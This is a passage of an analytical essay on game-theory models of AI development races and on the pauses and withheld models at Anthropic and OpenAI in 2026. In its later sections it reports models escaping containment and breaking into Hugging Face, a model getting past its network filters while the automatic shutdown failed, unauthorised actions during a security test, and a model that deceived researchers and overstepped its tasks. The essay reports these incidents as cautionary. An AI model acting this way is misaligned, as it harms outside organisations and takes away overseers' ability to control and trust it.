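If the chance of disaster is 10 percent and the follower's chance of winning is 20 percent, the follower gambles when enmity is above 0.33. If its chance of winning is 2 percent, it gambles only when enmity is above 0.83.

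A follower is most worrying when it is behind but still capable. If it caught up, the danger might fall, because it could compete with a system it understood better. Stafford and colleagues find that a gap is riskier than a tie when enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable. If either enmity or the follower's capability is low, a tie is riskier. The leader may also take more risks to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

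Safety plans that depend on the leading company pausing have a serious problem, because the pause makes only that company's systems safer. A rival a few months behind may already have systems capable of doing great harm. A wider lead helps only if the rival gives up or can no longer build anything dangerous.

There is a little experimental evidence that people behave like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people competed in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. People who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and so did people whose opponent had just chosen it.

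The experiment only weakly supports the model. These results came from an exploratory analysis after the planned predictions had failed, including the prediction that raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent would make a difference. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for players' first choices. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt others.

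### Without a finish line

AI companies earn money throughout the race, and no single moment decides the winner. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds in which faster teams get a larger share of the income, but a team caught cutting corners gets none for that round. Suppose two teams share an income of 100 each round, and precautions cost each team 5. If both take precautions, each earns 45. If one cuts corners and works 1.5 times as fast, it earns 60, or nothing if it is caught. Cutting corners therefore raises its average income only if its chance of being caught is below 25 percent. Near the end of the race, the final prize matters more than the income, so the risk of being caught deters teams less.

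Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, removed the finish line altogether. Two companies can speed up, pause or resume whenever they like. The safe level of capability rises at a speed *g*, where 1 is the speed of a company racing flat out, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more capable company is above that level. A company's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. What happens depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as costly as the changing risk companies actually face:

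| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour | Range if *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing | Above 1 |

When the companies are pacing, a leader near the safe level lets its rival catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader gives up its whole lead because it expects the rival to slow down once they are level. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it may race too. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, letting the rival catch up would reduce the leader's payoff by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to deter it from slowing down. A leader already far above the safe level keeps racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

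So a wide lead may not be necessary if the companies expect each other to slow down. This depends partly on how much they can see of each other's work. If a company can hide its newest models for *L* months, it can secretly gain *L*(1 − *g*) months on a rival that is pacing. With *g* at 0.5 and models hidden for three months, the gain is 1.5 months. Letting outside evaluators report on unreleased models would reduce the temptation to do this, and at middling levels of risk it could determine whether companies pace or race.

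In the basic model, by contrast, information about rivals is harmful. Teams choose their level of safety only once, so if they learn that a rival is close, they can use that information only to decide how much safety to cut. In a continuing race, companies can respond when they see a rival slow down or speed up.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a company that stops can't start again and, once the risk is high enough, each company wants to stop only if the other does. Both stop by a predictable point if each sees immediately that the other has stopped, but they may race until disaster if the delay in seeing this is long enough. Trust also matters, because a company that thinks its rival will probably never stop has little reason to stop first. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can even make stopping less likely for a while, because each company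 loses less by waiting for the other to go first.

### When second place is worth something

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In its main case, a country that races has a safety level of 0.85. If that means a 15 percent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with 0, racing is worth at most 0.85, even to a country certain to win. If its rival holds back, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning does better to hold back too whenever *W* is below 0.75. A leader with an even chance does better to hold back only when *W* is below 0.3. A big lead therefore makes restraint more attractive, provided the rival holds back.

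*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a prize worth half the industry's final value. All three divide the other half equally. Being early improves a company's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. By Gan's formula, a company four months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 40 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

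The company would give up little for four months of safety work, but it would also gain little. At racing speed, the three companies have a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If one of them delays by a month, the chance rises to about 25.7 percent. The extra safety raises that company's expected payoff, but the delay lowers it by about as much, mostly by reducing the company's odds of winning. If all three delay by a month, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises to about 27 percent and each company's odds of winning stay the same. Each company therefore benefits far more from a common rule than from slowing down alone.

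| Situation | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with being early half as important | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

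Gan set the importance of being early to make three companies race at the speed he had assumed, so the model does not show that companies really race this hard. Its comparisons are more useful. As in the basic model, more competitors usually mean more danger. If every company published its capability research immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. For a similar reason, Plan A would require companies to publish their research, though foreign rivals could use it too.

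Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of companies racing. As that number grows, a fixed pool of resources shifts from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, companies race even though they would expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

### Safety that doesn't slow a developer down

The basic model assumes that every precaution slows a developer down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper, objected that developers need some safety just to make AI that works in the real world.

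Suppose that customers insist on half of complete safety, so providing that much doesn't slow a developer down. In the narrow-gap example, the leader can add its advantage of 0.1 to this 0.5, and its safety rises from 0.125 to 0.6. The follower can't overtake, because it wouldn't gain speed by dropping the safety that customers insist on. A wider gap still allows more safety, but a narrow one is much less dangerous than before. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the safety that customers want also prevents catastrophes.

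Making AI safer can also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model, making every company devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to only 54 percent, partly because the companies respond by racing harder. Stafford and colleagues find that making a powerful technology somewhat safer can raise the overall risk, because countries that would have waited now use it.

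### What developers want

Most of the models behind these results don't assume that developers care only about winning. In the basic model, teams fear a disaster, and unless enmity is at its highest, they would rather see a rival succeed than have a disaster happen. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies care only about their own profits, but they still slow down when the danger is great enough and they expect their rivals to slow down too. Slowing down would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

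Real developers say they want something similar. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that. If they meant it, they face the same trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described between countries.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that make such cooperation more likely:

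- **High trust.** Each developer expects the others to cooperate.
- **Shared upside.** They all gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- **Shared downside.** They all lose a lot if nobody is.
- **Low exposure.** A developer loses little if it is careful and the others are not.
- **Low advantage.** A developer gains little by being careless while the others are careful.

A narrow lead makes exposure and advantage worse, but it does not change what they would all lose in a disaster.

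A leader can use what it has learned, as well as the time it has gained, to make the race safer. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the reward for winning is large, whether the deal can work depends on how far ahead the leader is.

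## Delays, pauses and withheld models so far

In most of these models, a leader with a close rival can slow down only a little. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped work or withheld AI models several times in 2026, when they were seldom more than a few months apart. The training pauses lasted weeks, and most began after something had gone wrong.

### Claude and GPT-4 before their release

Amodei has given two reasons for holding back the first version of Claude in 2022. One was his fear of setting off an arms race. He gave the other in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, saying that Anthropic delayed the release by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe such new technology was. A company can finish testing a model during a delay, but waiting doesn't remove the risk of starting a race.

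GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, the document in which OpenAI described the model's risks. OpenAI held it back until March 2023 and spent those seven months testing it, having outside experts attack it, and adding safeguards. The company could wait because no rival released a model that matched GPT-4 until about a year after its release, and ChatGPT was attracting users with an older, weaker model in the meantime.

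Anthropic's sacrifice was mainly commercial. OpenAI had a better model than Claude by August 2022, so Anthropic had no technical lead to give up. By waiting, it lost the chance to launch the first popular chatbot.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos models from general release for four months. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) traces the leading companies' caution that summer to these models, which went beyond earlier ones in both defending and attacking computer systems.

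If Amodei is right that restricting the release used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead, it was the largest loss in any of the 2026 cases. But he was probably describing a commercial lead, because a restricted release doesn't stop a company's own researchers from using the model.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Late that month Anthropic reported two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

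OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once it was secure. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. When it disclosed this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research was to move first. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

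On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after testing its Astra model, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at this level needs strong enough safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

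OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a threshold commitment can stop work inside a company. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, and neither of its August statements used rivals as a reason to continue. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. The threshold was probably not the only cause, though. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its statement listed the break-in first among its reasons for acting.

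On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that only businesses could use it at first, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders can't tell how much of those 27 days was delay without knowing when OpenAI originally meant to release Astra.

Anthropic also paused some training, but said so later. At the start of September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. On 14 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The dates suggest that some of its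 training was paused at the time, or had been very recently.

Both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning for the incidents. A model trained this way may learn to get a high score by cheating or breaking rules. The pauses therefore stopped the stage of training that seemed to be producing the bad behaviour.

### An escape and a cancelled model

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models found a gap in the filters that kept it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm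 on the most serious alerts before pausing the activity, so stopping the model took about five times as long as the rules allowed.

OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It set no restart date, but before resuming it had to confirm that its fixes worked and complete further attacks on its own defences. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with better alignment. The company still released products during the pause, including the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models.

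OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, this time with no internet access for frontier models, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. By then, OpenAI had begun searching for other weaknesses through which a model might escape. In the week OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups reviewing its systems, reported that they had found several new weaknesses.

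On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the reason was safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) said that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a big improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. That ability made its faults more serious, because a model that misbehaves is more dangerous when nobody is watching each step.

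### Anthropic's measures in November

After Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, the popular commentator Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed both companies' pauses but asked them to act "proactively" next time. Amodei described Anthropic's November measures similarly, writing that no incident had caused the delay to its next pretraining run. The company would extend the delay beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.

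Anthropic combined the delay with three other measures. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. The company also adopted its 14-day waiting period and was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months.

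Of these measures, the staff transfer may set the company back the most. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that people are leaving the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, which do much of the work of advancing the frontier. Those transferred include several of the company's most senior capabilities leads. The company can make up the time lost by postponing a training run, especially if research continues in the meantime, but a team may work more slowly for as long as its leaders are gone.

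Anthropic had been a public company for 11 days when Amodei announced the measures. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Newly listed shares can swing for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any delay.

Anthropic may also have chosen a time when slowing down would do relatively little harm to its competitive position. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. He also suspected that Anthropic was less worried about China because Chinese companies were finding American models harder to copy. If he is right, Anthropic slowed down when it thought its lead was large enough to allow it, as the plans for spending a lead recommend.

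### Which delays cost a lead

The table compares the cases. Leads between companies refer to public models unless it says otherwise, and use the estimates given earlier.

| Case | What the developer held back | How long | Reason | Lead at the time | What rivals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | Release | About 6 months | Doubts about safety; fear of a race | None over OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 | OpenAI launched the first popular chatbot |
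| GPT-4, 2022–2023 | Release | About 7 months | Testing and safeguards | About 12 months | Little |
| Mythos, 2026 | General release | 4 months | Apparently its cyber abilities | Several months, according to Amodei | A significant part of that lead, according to Amodei |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training and internal use | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | The break-in and Astra's cyber abilities | None | Probably little, as Anthropic paused too |
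| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents | Ahead, by an unknown margin | OpenAI took first place on 3 September |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and use with tools | 11 days | A model's escape | At most 1.7 months | Anthropic drew level that month |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release | For good; its successor was out by 17 November | Deception and overstepping its tasks | At most 1.7 months | Anthropic held first place alone for up to 8 days |
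| Anthropic, November 2026 | Next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | 4.3 months on 9 November, roughly none by 17 November | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters improve | Misuse | The same | Too early to tell |

The last column doesn't prove that a delay caused a rival's gain. OpenAI had been developing Astra for some time, so it might have taken first place in September even if Anthropic had kept training all summer.

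Anthropic's six-week delay in November is the longest training delay with a stated length, but by the AI Futures Project's model it set the company back only two or three days. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September may have set it back further, because its researchers also lost access to the best models. If OpenAI lost half of its research labour for that time, counting work by AI, then by Greenblatt's formula progress would fall to 0.5^0.55, or 68 percent of its usual speed, and the company would lose about three and a half days. This estimate leaves out the training that stopped and the run OpenAI abandoned.

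OpenAI's new monitoring will continue to slow its research after the pauses end. The company estimates that monitoring needs extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference it covers (inference is running a model rather than training it). If a third of OpenAI's research computing power goes to monitored inference, the company has about 6 percent less for other research, and progress slows by about 3 percent, or ten days a year. The one-third share is a guess, but a permanent safeguard can clearly reduce a developer's lead as much as a pause that makes the news.

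OpenAI probably gave up little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Few businesses would want a model that lies and uses applications without permission, so the company had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back. Customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a better model, since OpenAI had planned the launch for October and released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. Holding back GPT-4 also partly served OpenAI's commercial interests, because some of the testing before its release made it a better product.

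The pauses after break-ins and escapes are also less of a sacrifice than they look. A company whose models attack other organisations' computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and official inquiries. The Hugging Face attack led to a Senate investigation, and OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Even a company that cares only about winning may lose less by stopping for two weeks than by carrying on.

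Close rivals have not made caution impossible. OpenAI stopped its frontier training in September, when it was less than two months ahead at best, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November, when OpenAI was level with it. Both companies evidently think they can delay for a few weeks without losing the race.

A few weeks is much less than most of the plans require. Greenblatt's Plan C requires two to nine months, and the closest equivalent in 2026 was the restricted release of Mythos, during which Anthropic could continue its own research. No developer is known to have given up months of research progress when nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic's November delay is the closest in motive, because it was a precaution, but the modelled estimate is that it used up only days of lead.

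However, length may be the wrong measure of a pause. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether a company does so by choice or because it has to. By her test, an 11-day pause is long enough if the company fixes the problem in that time. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood reported in October suggest that OpenAI had not fixed everything before it restarted, though it isn't clear that any of them was serious enough to justify waiting longer.

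### Whether competition has shortened testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had sometimes had only days to evaluate new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Its sources, people familiar with the testing, attributed this to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation could explain some of the difference, but automated tests are less likely to find a problem that nobody has thought to look for.

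The timing fits the measured gaps, since OpenAI had lost its long GPT-4 lead by early 2025. Close competition seems to have shortened testing while the models still looked fairly harmless. In 2026, after its models had done real damage, OpenAI added tests and monitoring even though its rivals were just as close.

OpenAI had been treating Astra as possibly Critical since 7 August and had been strengthening its safeguards for weeks when it announced on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later, when, according to Semafor, the company was trying to regain the initiative. The two days between the announcements might make the release look rushed, but they are little indication of how long the tests lasted.

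Competition can also limit a pause even when no particular test is cut. Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more careful, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a better model. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard companies found it to verify alignment internally. Pressure from staff can favor a pause. Freedman thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate, and that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several of its senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems.

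### What outsiders can check

Outsiders mostly have to take a company's word that it has slowed down. Siegler lists the explanations cynics gave in August: the leading companies wanted to keep out competitors, wanted to cut spending before selling shares, or had run out of computing power. A shortage of computing power might explain a postponed training run, but not why OpenAI in September discarded one it had already paid for.

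Anthropic's November delay is harder to check. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining new models and planned to spend the time refining them anyway. This is possible, since Anthropic did have a much stronger unreleased model that month. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone at the company would expose such a public deception. The risk of exposure gives some protection against an outright lie, but less against the company presenting a normal gap between training runs as a delay.

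The companies have responded mainly by bringing in outside reviewers. Both asked METR to review the summer's incidents, OpenAI also brought in Redwood Research, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The October findings show that outside reviewers can find weaknesses a company has missed. But to confirm a pause, they would also need to see what the company's chips were doing while training was supposed to have stopped.

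Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions, and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Anthropic largely agreed about verification and called for a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

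Late disclosure makes such coordination difficult. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies that want to slow down together need to see quickly when a rival stops or restarts. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause only after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only around the start of September. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, a day before The Jakarta Post reported it in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have waited about three weeks too long.
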